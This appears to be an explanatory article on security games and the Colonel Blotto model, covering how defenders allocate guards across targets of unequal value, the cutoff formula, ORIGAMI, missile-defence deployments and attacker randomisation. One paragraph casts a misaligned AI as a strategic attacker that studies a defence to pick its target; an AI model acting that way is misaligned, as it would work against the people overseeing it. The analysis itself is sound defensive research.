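# Unequal target values and attacker concentration on high-value targets

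## The problem of defending targets of unequal worth

Governments, companies and armies usually have more places to protect than they can protect fully, and some of those places matter far more than others. The problem of defending targets of unequal worth is how to divide a limited defence among them when an attacker chooses where to strike and can take the defence into account. Mathematicians, economists and operations researchers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1920s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Airport police, air marshals and coast guards have used the results to plan patrols.

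A defender who always guards the most valuable place invites an attack on the next most valuable, and one who guards every place equally wastes effort protecting places no sensible attacker would target.

### Two warehouses and one watchman

Suppose a trader owns two warehouses. The larger holds goods worth 6 and the smaller holds goods worth 4, in any unit of money. A thief will try once to rob one of them. The trader employs one watchman, who can be in only one warehouse at a time and always stops a thief who comes to the one he is in.

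A target's value is what a successful attack on it is worth to a player. The attacker and the defender may value a target differently, but here the thief and the trader both value the larger warehouse at 6 and the smaller at 4. A side's budget is the total resources it can divide among targets. The trader has one watchman's nights, and the thief has one attempt. Coverage is the probability that the defence stops an attack on a given target. If the watchman spends a randomly chosen 30% of his nights at the larger warehouse and the rest at the smaller, their coverage is 0.3 and 0.7. The thief's expected gain from a target is its value multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds, which is 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 for the larger warehouse and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for the smaller. A thief who knows the percentages attacks the larger.

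Because the thief's gain is the trader's loss, this is a zero-sum game. If the watchman is always at the larger warehouse, the thief takes 4 from the smaller, and if he is always at the smaller, the thief takes 6 from the larger. The trader does better with a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let c be the probability that the watchman is at the larger warehouse. The thief then expects 6(1 − c) from the larger and 4c from the smaller, and will choose whichever is higher. Raising c lowers the first and raises the second, so the trader's expected loss is lowest when the two are equal. Solving 6(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 0.6 and an expected loss of 2.4. Knowing c doesn't help the thief unless he can also find out where the watchman is that night.

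The thief can make a corresponding calculation. If he goes to the larger warehouse with probability q, the trader expects to lose 4(1 − q) with the watchman posted at the larger and 6q with him posted at the smaller. Both equal 2.4 when q = 0.4. The thief visits the smaller warehouse more often because the watchman is there less. The two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that, in two-player games of this kind, the lowest limit the trader can guarantee on his expected loss equals the highest expected gain the thief can guarantee himself.

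### Why an attacker is not like a fire

Suppose the threat is an accidental fire instead of a thief. A fire is equally likely to start in either warehouse, wherever the watchman is, and he puts out any fire he is present for. The expected loss from a fire is ½ × 6(1 − c) + ½ × 4c, or 3 − c, which is lowest when c is 1. The trader should therefore post the watchman permanently at the larger warehouse, for an expected loss of 2. The same posting would lose 4 against the thief.

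Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how best to divide a limited resource among sites, assuming that each unit of defence has a constant effect. They found that the best policy concentrates resources on the priority sites where they achieve most when threats are random, but spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating in proportion.

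Some analysts do not accept that terrorism and mechanical failure need different kinds of risk analysis. A standard formula in American homeland security multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences, as an engineer would for a valve failure. Its defenders argue that every probability, whether of an attack or a valve failure, is conditional on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking chooses the third because the top two are too well defended and the bottom two are too unlikely to work. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker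 has read it.

Secrecy does not remove the difficulty. In Brown and Cox's worked example, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Success would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or the toll of each to 200,000. On those odds the attacker picks B, so the defender should put everything into defending against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work, and will try A if it would not. Defending only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Brown and Cox grant that the conventional answer would still be correct if the attacker's research barely changed the odds. The size of the error therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn, which the defender often cannot know.

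An attacker can also change how hard it tries. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models the attacker's effort as a response to defence, and finds that stronger protection can reduce that effort, because the attack becomes less worthwhile, or increase it, because the attacker compensates for worse odds. Zhuang and Bier offer the model only for qualitative insight, since its parameters are hard to estimate in practice. Nearly all the numbers in this field call for the same caution, because they usually rest on somebody's judgement of what a target is worth.

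### Five targets and one guard

Two targets are too few to show every effect of unequal values, so this example has five, worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1 to both sides. One guard can divide his time among them in any proportions, and he always stops an attack where he is present. The attacker makes one attempt, knows the proportions but not where the guard is, and neither gains nor loses anything if the attempt fails. The figures are invented and the assumptions are strict, but they keep the arithmetic short enough to check by hand.

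The table gives the attacker's expected gain at each target under three plans a reasonable person might propose.

| Target value | Equal time at each | Time in proportion to value | Always at the top target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Attacker's best | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8 |

Equal time and total concentration are equally bad. Proportional time is better, but still not good. The guard spends 3/26 of his time, about 12%, at the two least valuable targets, although an attacker who can expect 6.2 elsewhere would ignore them even if they were unguarded. With two targets and one guard, proportional time is the best plan, as the warehouses' 0.6 and 0.4 show, but this no longer holds with a third target. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) criticizes equal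 guarding for ignoring the differences between targets, and weighting by value for ignoring how an intelligent attacker responds to the weights. The best plan for the five targets leaves the least valuable of them unguarded.

### Guarding against a strike, or fighting everywhere

The warehouses and the five targets belong to a family of models that researchers call security games, in which a defender guards targets and an attacker strikes one, or sometimes a few. In the usual version, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities before picking a target. Economists call such leader-and-follower games Stackelberg games. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard was there, so the only feature of the defence that affects the outcome is each target's coverage, the probability that it is guarded. Given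 those coverages, the targets that offer the attacker the highest expected gain make up the attack set.

Security games need not be zero-sum, and a failed attack can carry a penalty for the attacker. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards. The target the attacker most wants is worth 10 to it if the attack succeeds and −5 if it fails. The best coverages are 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, which bring the attacker's expected payoff to zero at every target, so all four are in the attack set. The defender, however, expects to lose 0.5 from an attack on the first target and about 4.7 from an attack on the fourth. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that suits the defender best. The defender can usually bring this about by slightly reducing coverage of the target it would rather see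 attacked.

Defenders often do not know whether an attacker will watch their patrols before striking. This matters less when the attacker can hit only one target. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), a defender who plans for an observant attacker is then also playing a best response to one who cannot observe, as long as any part of a feasible patrol is itself a feasible patrol. This result fails in a relatively large number of games where the attacker can hit several targets at once.

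In the other family, both sides spread forces over all the targets at once. The model is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide fixed budgets over several battlefields and the larger force wins each. A mixed strategy in this game randomises over ways of dividing the whole budget. Suppose each side has 3 units to place on three equally valuable hills. If one commander is known to place 1 on each, the opponent can win two hills by sending 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Any other fixed division can be beaten in a similar way. Equilibria exist, but they are much harder to find than the warehouse solution, especially when the hills differ in value.

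### From Borel to the airports

Émile Borel published the first version of the Blotto game in 1921. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), he worked out equilibrium play for equal forces on three battlefields of equal value. Gross and Wagner (1950) introduced unequal values in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND Corporation working paper in which a colonel and his enemy contest hills "of different value". Paarporn and Marden credit them with the full solution for two hills. For equal forces, Gross and Wagner also solved the game with three hills of any values and with any larger number of hills of equal value.

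In the same years, RAND (1951) sorted defensive weapons into local and area defence in an air defence study for the Air Force. Its more mathematical work also dealt with local defence. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) looked for the best attack and defence when each side knows the other's capacity but not its choice. In *Algorithm for computing optimum distribution of local defense*, Dantzig (1952) instead distributed defence units over locations on the assumption that the opponent will discover the assignment and then do as much damage as it can. Together, the two papers covered both hidden and observed defences half a century before security games had their name.

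Military strategists remained interested in Blotto games through the 1950s and 1960s, but research on them was then sparse for decades. The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought new attention to the wider problem of defending targets. By 2002 three firms had produced terrorism risk models for insurers. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Gordon Woo, who built one of the models, said that methods designed for natural catastrophes were inadequate and that he had used game theory. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out a defender's best allocation when sites are independent, when border defence or intelligence can protect all of them at once, when the threat is partly natural, and when the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. In the same year the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program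 called ARMOR to randomise their checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a scheduler for flights in 2009. Research on Blotto games revived separately, after the economist Brian Roberson solved the case of unequal forces on three or more equal battlefields in 2006.

The problem now also arises with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. A capable system of that kind would be more like the thief than the fire, since it could study a defence and choose its target accordingly. We need to know how the attacker values each target to apply the theory, and this is much less clear for such a system than it was for an enemy air force.

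## Why the least valuable targets are left unguarded

With one guard and five targets worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, the best plan gives 53% of the guard's time to the first target, 41% to the second, 6% to the third and none to the last two. An attacker who knows the plan can expect at most 4.71 from a single attempt, compared with 8 if the guard's time is split equally and 6.15 if it is split in proportion to value. The same calculation works for any list of values.

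### Finding the cutoff

A defender has m guards for a larger number of targets, whose values in descending order are v₁, v₂ and so on. Each target has a coverage c between 0 and 1, the share of time it is guarded. The coverages add up to m, because a guard who spends half his time at one target has only half left for the others. The attacker strikes once, at the target with the highest v(1 − c), and the defender wants to make that maximum as low as possible.

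Suppose the defender wants to keep the attacker's expected gain at or below a ceiling u at every target. Attacking a target of value v with coverage c has an expected gain of v(1 − c), so the target needs coverage of at least 1 − u/v. A target worth u or less needs no coverage, since even a certain success there would bring the attacker no more than u. For the five targets, a ceiling of 5 requires 0.5 of a guard at the top target and 0.375 at the next, or 0.875 in all. A ceiling of 2 requires 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, or 2.15 guards. A lower ceiling always requires more coverage, so the lowest ceiling achievable with one guard is between 2 and 5.

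At the lowest affordable ceiling the guarded targets use up the whole budget. If there are k of them, adding up 1 − u/v over all k gives m, and rearranging gives

u = (k − m) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₖ)

No other plan does as well. To limit the attacker's expected payoff to u, a plan must guard each target of value v > u with probability at least 1 − u/v. These minimums already add up to m, the total coverage available, so none is left for targets worth less than u.

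The correct k, the number of targets guarded, is the one for which the formula gives the largest value. For one guard and the five targets, k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 0, 4.44, 4.71, 3.24 and 2.08, so the defender guards the top three targets and the attacker's expected gain is 4.71. The top k targets can share at most m guards, so for every k the attacker's best expected gain is at least (k − m) divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those targets' values. The defender therefore cannot hold the attacker to the smaller figures at k = 4 and k = 5. At k = 4, for example, the target worth 2 would need a coverage of −0.62.

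*Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources* (Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld, 2011) derives the same formula by an exchange argument. If a guarded target offers the attacker less than the best targets do, the defender can lower the attacker's best gain by moving a little coverage from that target to the best ones. When no such improvement is possible, the attacker's expected gain is the same at every guarded target.

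Under the proportional plan, the attacker's best gain is 6.15. Moving the guard's time from the bottom two targets to the top two, most of it to the first, cuts that gain to 5.30. The target worth 5 yields only 4.04, so some of its coverage can also move to the top two. These moves stop when the top three targets all yield 4.71.

The cutoff depends on the whole list of values. If somebody builds a sixth target worth 10, one guard's cutoff rises from 4.71 to 6.15, and the target worth 5 loses its small share although nothing about it has changed. Doubling every value doubles the cutoff and leaves the coverages as they were, so the defender needs only the ratios between values. (This holds when a failed attack costs the attacker nothing.)

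### Adding guards

The table gives the best plan for each number of guards from one to four, with the attacker's best gain under that plan and under the two simpler rules. If the proportional rule would put more than one guard at a target, the surplus goes to the remaining targets in proportion to value.

| Guards | Coverage of 10 | of 8 | of 5 | of 2 | of 1 | Attacker's best gain | With equal coverage | With proportional coverage |
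|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 4.71 | 8.00 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.00 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.08 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

With two guards, the targets worth 2 and 1 are still unguarded. The target worth 2 is first covered when the budget exceeds 2.15 guards, and the target worth 1 when it exceeds 3.075. With three guards, the cutoff is 1.08, so the target worth 1 is only just below it.

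Each extra guard achieves less than the one before. The first lowers the attacker's best gain by 5.29, the second by 2.35 and the third by 1.27, because later guards have to keep the attacker's gain equal across more targets. With one guard, shifting a tenth of his time to the two least valuable targets raises the attacker's best gain by about 0.24, to 4.94, and protects nothing that the attacker was going to hit.

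### ORIGAMI

With five targets a person can try every k. The US Federal Air Marshal Service had a much larger problem, with about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day by US airlines and far too few marshals. Earlier methods listed every way of assigning guards to targets. That was feasible at Los Angeles airport, with roughly 800 assignments, but 10 guards and 100 targets already give 1.7 × 10¹³. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, avoided the listing by working directly with one coverage figure per target. Their fastest method, ORIGAMI, builds up the attack set one target at a time:

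1. Sort the targets by what an unopposed attack is worth to the attacker. Put the top one in the attack set, with no coverage yet.
2. Work out how much more coverage each target in the set needs to bring its expected gain down to the value of the next target on the list.
3. If the budget can pay for all of that, spend it, add the next target to the set and return to step 2.
4. If it can't, divide what remains among the targets already in the set so that their expected gains fall together, and stop. When a failed attack is worth nothing, the shares are in proportion to 1/v.
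5. Stop as well if any target reaches a coverage of 1, because no further guarding can lower the attacker's gain there.

On the five targets with one guard, lowering the attacker's expected payoff on the top target to 8 takes 0.2 of the guard's coverage and leaves 0.8. Lowering the payoff on the top two to 5 takes another 0.3 on the first and 0.375 on the second, leaving 0.125. Lowering it to 2 on the top three would take 1.275 more, which is more than remains, so the method stops adding targets. It divides the last 0.125 among the three as 0.029, 0.037 and 0.059, which gives the coverages in the table's first row.

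Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that the defender cannot improve on the result. The budget is spent, so extra coverage for one target in the set must come from another, and the attacker would switch to the target that lost coverage. A target outside the set could become attractive enough to join it only if every target in the set had more coverage than the budget allows. The calculation does not use the defender's own valuations. It assumes only that the defender always prefers an attacked target to be covered and that the attacker always prefers it not to be.

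The number of steps ORIGAMI takes grows with the square of n, the number of targets. Lerma and colleagues reduced this to n log n in general, and to a number proportional to n when a stopped attack is worth nothing. Their faster method starts from the middle of the list and discards about half of the undecided targets in each round.

If a failed attack also costs the attacker something, such as prison or a lost weapon, the cutoff falls. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, give the formula for this case. When the attacker loses p at any target where it fails, the k guarded targets settle at

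u = (sum of v/(v + p) − m) / (sum of 1/(v + p))

With one guard and an attacker who loses 10 on a failed attack, the cutoff for the five targets is 1.74 instead of 4.71. The target worth 2 is then above the cutoff and gets about 2% of the guard's time. Shi and colleagues mainly study a defender who can also pay to change the attacker's payoffs, for example when rangers set a higher fine for poaching in the core of a park. They show that at least one optimal plan uses no guards or money on targets outside the attack set.

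### Walls instead of watchmen

So far, the guard has been someone whose location on a given night is uncertain. Much protection is fixed, though, and a state usually has to spend much of its budget on it before an attacker decides what to do. A wall that stops half of all attacks has the same effect on v(1 − c) as a guard who is at the site half the time, so the cutoff applies to both, even though the defender has no location to keep secret when using walls.

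Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a game in which a defender divides a limited budget over several sites and an attacker sees the division before picking one. Unlike many Blotto games, this one always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The defender makes the same division in every equilibrium, and the attacker has a single best reply, apart from coincidences in the numbers.

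In Powell's model, the defender keeps the attacker's best gain as low as possible, even though the game is not zero-sum and the defender's losses can differ from the attacker's gains. If the defender instead moved protection towards the site it cared about most, the attacker would strike one of the sites that had lost protection. When several sites are equally good for the attacker, in equilibrium it strikes the one where an attack harms the defender least, as in the standard solution of security games.

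A cutoff can appear even if the attacker doesn't see the defence. In *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) let both sides choose simultaneously and assume that each unit of a resource removes a fixed amount of expected damage at a site. In equilibrium, the defender reduces damage to a common level at every site that starts above it and leaves the other sites unguarded. If the five targets are sites and each unit of money removes one unit of damage, a budget of 11 is best split 6, 4 and 1 among the top three, which brings each down to 4.

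Against a threat that does not respond to defenses, such as a flood, at least one optimal plan has no more partly protected sites than there are types of resource, according to the same paper. With one type of resource, this plan fully protects some sites, partly protects at most one, and leaves the rest unprotected.

Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum also find that a defender with one kind of resource never has to undo earlier spending when the budget grows, because no site's share falls. A defender with two kinds may have to. In their example, two sites face damage of 2 and 1, and the defender has one unit of a first resource, which is best placed at the larger site. Then two units of a second resource arrive, and these work much better at the larger site than at the smaller. The best plan now moves the first resource to the smaller site and puts all of the second at the larger, which reduces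 the damage at each site to 0.4. If the first resource were fixed in place, the defender could not get the damage at both sites below 0.68. This is a reason for a government that builds its defences over several years to keep some of them movable.

### The older principle from missile defence

Missile defence analysts had reached a similar rule long before work on security games began. Dantzig's 1952 algorithm deals with a harder problem than a single strike, because the attacker has many weapons to spread across the targets. No formula as short as the cutoff covers that case. The later paper *Lagrange Multipliers and the Optimal Allocation of Defense Resources* describes a method that finds the attacker's best reply exactly and the defender's best allocation approximately, with a way to bound the error.

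Prim-Read deployments are a family of solutions for the case where missiles arrive at each target one after another. The defender must decide how many interceptors to fire at each missile without knowing how many more will follow. In a Prim-Read deployment, the defender chooses a number of attacking missiles, p, and divides the interceptors among them so that each has the same chance of being the one that destroys the target.

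Suppose p is 4. The first weapon should get through with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/2 and the fourth with certainty. Each then has a 1/4 chance of destroying the target, because a later weapon can destroy it only if the earlier ones have failed. If an interceptor works half the time, the defender needs two interceptors for the first weapon, about 1.6 for the second (in practice one or two), one for the third and none for the fourth.

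Karr's study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (1981), links these deployments to what he calls the target defense principle. Under this principle, defended targets must remain more attractive to the attacker than undefended ones, up to the point where their destruction is certain. Otherwise the attacker avoids the interceptors and the defender has wasted them. On this view, the defender protects some targets to make the attacker use so many weapons on them that it cannot attack all the others.

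For the five targets, a defender might set p at 4 for the target worth 10, 3 for the one worth 8 and 2 for the one worth 5. A weapon aimed at one of these three then destroys an average value of between 2.5 and 2.67, while a weapon aimed at an undefended target destroys 2 or 1. An attacker with up to nine weapons therefore has no reason to attack the undefended pair. The inequality is the same as in the one-strike game, with value destroyed per weapon in place of expected gain.

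Karr acknowledges how much the principle leaves to judgement. His reasons for making every weapon aimed at defended targets equally effective include limiting the most that any single weapon can achieve and what he calls "somewhat vague grounds of symmetry and uniformity". His optimality results also depend on the strict conditions that the defender detects every weapon and knows where it is heading, that one weapon that gets through always destroys its target, and that neither side can redirect anything during the attack. He also shows that Prim-Read deployments are not optimal in some situations of interest.

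### When guards sometimes fail

Real guards do not stop every attack at their posts. Suppose a guard stops only 80% of attacks on the target he is guarding. He is then worth 0.8 of a perfect guard, and replacing m with 0.8m in the formula gives a cutoff of 5.33. The target worth 5 is now below the cutoff, so the guard divides his time between the top two targets, spending 58% of it on the more valuable one and 42% on the other. Less reliable protection thus leaves more targets unguarded, which may seem backwards to readers who expect a weaker defence to be spread more widely.

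With a larger budget, a guard can stay at the target worth 10 all the time. If only one guard at a time can be useful at a target, the attacker can still expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 there. About 2.7 guards in total are enough to hold the attacker's expected gain to 2 at every other target as well. The rest of a third guard's time cannot reduce the attacker's best gain, and the target worth 2 needs no protection.

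Lerma and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that guards some targets permanently, some part of the time and some not at all. The attacker expects the same gain from every target guarded part of the time, at least that much from those guarded permanently, and no more than that from those left unguarded.

Targets lose their guard in order of the attacker's expected gain from attacking each one unprotected, starting with the lowest. This gain can be less than the target's value. For example, if a target is worth 10 but seven in ten unopposed attacks on it fail, perhaps because it is underground or hard to find, the expected gain is 3. If this target were added to the example with five targets and one perfect guard, its expected gain would be below the cutoff of 4.71, so the best plan would leave it unguarded despite its value.

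### Guards who cannot be divided

With two guards at three targets, the defender can achieve coverage of 0.76, 0.71 and 0.53 by choosing at random which target to leave unguarded each night. The defender leaves the target worth 10 unguarded with probability 0.24, the one worth 8 with probability 0.29 and the one worth 5 with probability 0.47. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that this always works when any guard can go to any target, because every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to a whole number of guards is an average of assignments that use whole guards.

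Scheduling constraints can force a defender to guard even low-value targets. Suppose one guard must cover either the first and second of three targets or the second and third, much as an air marshal must fly out and back. Any lottery that gives the first and third targets half coverage each must then cover the second every time, even if its value is far below the cutoff. Some protection that looks wasteful may be a by-product of such constraints, in which case it requires no extra resources.

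A more serious problem arises when guards cannot move and the attacker can see them. If each guard protects one target completely and the defender cannot randomise, its best option is to protect the most valuable targets, and the attacker then takes the most valuable one left. In the five-target example, this limits the attacker's gain to 8 with one guard, 5 with two and 2 with three, compared with 4.71, 2.35 and 1.08 for movable guards. The defender still leaves the least valuable targets unguarded, but loses about twice as much as it would with movable guards.

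The fact that interceptors come in whole units also matters when it takes several of them to save a target. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) considers a defender who assigns interceptors after the enemy has fired, when every weapon's destination is known. In one example, ten weapons are heading for the same asset. Each has a 90% chance of destroying it on arrival, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the weapon it engages. Ten interceptors, one per weapon, give the asset about a 14% chance of surviving, and twenty give it about 69%.

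With two such assets of equal value and twenty interceptors, splitting the interceptors between them saves an average of 0.27 assets, while concentrating them on one saves 0.69, so the defender should leave the other undefended. Hosein and Athans find that the assets worth defending have high values or few weapons heading for them, so a valuable asset under heavy attack may be the one to give up.

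In Hosein and Athans's model, the enemy has already committed its weapons, unlike an attacker who sees the defence before choosing targets. The computation is also much harder because the general problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means that no known method is sure to find the best assignment much faster than searching through nearly all the possibilities. Hosein and Athans give a near-optimal method for the special case where the chances of interception and destruction depend only on the asset under attack.

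### A minimum for every site

Governments rarely leave any region with nothing. The original formula for American homeland security grants guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money, so almost 40% of the total went out without regard to risk. In fiscal year 2008 the government halved the minimum to 0.375%. Critics have pointed to 2004, when general grants came to $37.94 per person in Wyoming and $5.03 in California.

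Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocation*, model a defender who must set aside a share of the budget for equal distribution and can allocate the rest freely, facing an attacker who sees the allocation. They find that the expected loss rises at an increasing rate as the reserved share grows. The increase is smaller when the total budget is larger, each dollar of defence is more effective, or the government distributes the reserved money in proportion to the value at risk.

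The attacker's gain accelerates in the same way with five targets. Requiring the single guard to spend at least 5% of his time at every target raises the attacker's best expected gain from 4.71 to 5.11. A 10% minimum raises it to 5.78 and a 15% minimum to 6.44. A 20% minimum takes up all of the guard's time and raises it to 8. A small minimum adds little to the attacker's gain, mostly because part of it goes to targets the guard would have covered anyway.

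These costs are calculated on the assumption that one calculating attacker is the only threat. The bottom two targets are safe from that attacker because the top three are more attractive, but they are still exposed to fire and to local thieves who will never travel to the top three. A defender who also faces such threats has a reason to set some minimum that the cutoff does not capture. Shan and Zhuang also note that the best plan is itself equitable in one sense, because it equalises expected losses across the defended targets. It treats those sites equally in the risk that remains, whereas the grant formula treated states equally in the money they received.

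## How the attacker divides its attacks among valuable targets

When one guard divides his time among the five targets in the best way, an attack on any of the top three has the same expected gain, 4.71, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one of them. But if it always attacked the same one, a guard who could predict this would wait there and every attack would fail. An attacker that expects the defender to anticipate its choice must therefore choose at random, with probabilities determined by the guard's incentives.

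### The attacker's probabilities

Suppose the attacker strikes target i with probability aᵢ. A guard posted there prevents an expected loss of aᵢvᵢ. If that product were larger at one target than at the others, the guard would stay there permanently, and the attacker would gain by moving some of its attacks elsewhere. In equilibrium the guard must be willing to divide his time, so the product has to be the same at every target he guards. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

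aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₖ)

where k is the number of guarded targets. For the targets worth 10, 8 and 5, the reciprocals are 0.1, 0.125 and 0.2, which add up to 0.425. The attacker therefore strikes them with probabilities 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47.

Each of the three targets then contributes an expected value of 2.35, for a total of 7.06. The guard can protect only one target, so the attacker is left with 4.71 wherever the guard stands. The defender's best plan also limits the attacker to 4.71, so neither side can do better. The table compares the attacker's plan with some alternatives, assuming that the guard knows the attacker's percentages and goes where he prevents the most loss.

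| How the attacker divides its attacks | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always the target worth 10 | 0 |
| Equally among all five targets | 3.20 |
| In proportion to value, top three | 3.87 |
| Equally among the top three | 4.33 |
| In proportion to 1/v, top two | 4.44 |
| In proportion to 1/v, top three | 4.71 |
| In proportion to 1/v, top four | 3.24 |

The three figures for 1/v match the cutoff formula for k = 2, 3 and 4. The attacker can guarantee itself any of them and picks the highest.

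In *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020) derive these probabilities for a zero-sum game in which neither side sees the other's choice. In their model, the defender removes the targets with the largest products aᵢvᵢ, and the attacker maximises the sum of the remaining products. They conclude that both sides randomise only over the targets with the highest values.

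A second guard lowers the attacker's gain by another 2.35, which halves it, but the attacker's probabilities do not change because the same three targets are still the ones worth guarding. With a third guard, the target worth 2 is also guarded. The attacker's probabilities then become 0.11, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.54, so more than half of its attacks fall on that target, which is worth a fifth as much as the most valuable one.

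### Two meanings of concentration

The theory supports the claim that attackers concentrate on high-value targets if this means that they strike only within the valuable group, but not if it means that they strike the most valuable target most often. With one guard, the attacker never strikes the targets worth 2 and 1, because even an attack that was certain to succeed there would bring less than 4.71.

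The theory does not support the claim that the attacker strikes more valuable targets more often. The attacker strikes the target worth 10 half as often as the target worth 5. The guard spends 53% of his time at the target worth 10 and 6% at the target worth 5, so he is away from them 47% and 94% of the time. The attack probabilities are exactly half of those figures.

The attacker rarely strikes the best target because more frequent attacks would lead the guard to stay there full time. Sending one attack in four to a target worth 10 gives the guard as much reason to be there as sending one in two to a target worth 5. The attacker's average gain is the same at all three targets, so lower gains don't explain why it rarely strikes the best one.

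Attack counts alone could easily mislead an analyst into thinking that the attacker prefers the target worth 5 and that the guard is in the wrong place. About 27% of attempts fail, and 61% of the successful ones hit that target. But if the guard moved there permanently, an attacker that noticed could take 10 every time.

Raising a target's value can make attacks on it rarer. If the top target becomes worth 12 instead of 10, its coverage rises from 53% to 59% and the attacker's probability of striking it falls from 24% to 20%. This effect holds only while the same targets stay guarded. If the top target becomes worth 14, the target worth 5 falls below the cutoff and is no longer guarded. The attacker then chooses between the two remaining targets and strikes the top one 36% of the time.

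### When the two sides have different stakes

So far the attacker's gain has equalled the defender's loss. When they differ, the defender's coverage depends on the attacker's gains, because coverage has to make the guarded targets equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker's probabilities depend on the defender's losses, because a guard has to be equally useful at each of those targets. The formula for aᵢ still holds if vᵢ is the loss a guard prevents at target i.

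Suppose the defender would lose 20 if the target worth 5 to the attacker were hit. In the equilibrium where neither side sees the other's plan, the guard still spends 53%, 41% and 6% of his time at the three targets. The attacker now chooses them with probabilities 0.36, 0.45 and 0.18, so it strikes least often where the defender would lose most. The guard is willing to divide his time this way only because attacks on that target are rare.

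*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* confirms that the attacker's equilibrium strategy depends on the defender's payoffs, while the defender's own strategy does not. It also points out that an attacker who cannot see the coverage must therefore know how much the defender would lose at each target, an assumption that is much harder to justify in practice than assuming the attacker can watch the patrols.

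Adjusting the probabilities one target at a time works because each attack hits one target. In a network, a single attack may use several routes at once, so the adjusted probabilities may not correspond to any plan the attacker could carry out. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) finds that this difficulty disappears when the ratio between the two sides' payoffs is the same at every target. The game then behaves like a zero-sum one, and an attacker that responds optimally to any defence gets at least its equilibrium payoff.

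### An attacker that has seen the coverage

An attacker that knows the coverage, and knows the defender won't change it in response, doesn't need to randomise. It can strike any one of the top three targets every time and still expect 4.71. The probabilities of 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47 therefore predict the behaviour of attackers that cannot see the defence or that fear the defender will learn their habits. If the attacker can observe a fixed plan, the theory predicts the attack set but not how often the attacker strikes each target in it.

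Small errors in the defence can then change which target is attacked. Suppose the guard spends 52%, 42% and 6% of his time at the three targets, which is the best plan with one percentage point moved from the first to the second. The attacker's expected gains become 4.80, 4.64 and 4.70, and an attacker that knows them exactly always strikes the target worth 10. Moving a point the other way would send every attack to the target worth 8. The defender loses little in either case, since the attacker's gain rises by less than 0.1. But a record of such attacks would show heavy concentration on one target, and would be weak evidence of which target the attacker values most.

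### Attackers that dislike risk

The three targets offer the same expected gain at very different odds. Under the best plan, an attack succeeds 47% of the time at the target worth 10, 59% at the target worth 8 and 94% at the target worth 5. An attacker that dislikes risk would choose the target worth 5. Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as the prize grows. For example, if the attacker values each prize at its square root, its expected utilities are 1.49, 1.66 and 2.10, so it always attacks the third target.

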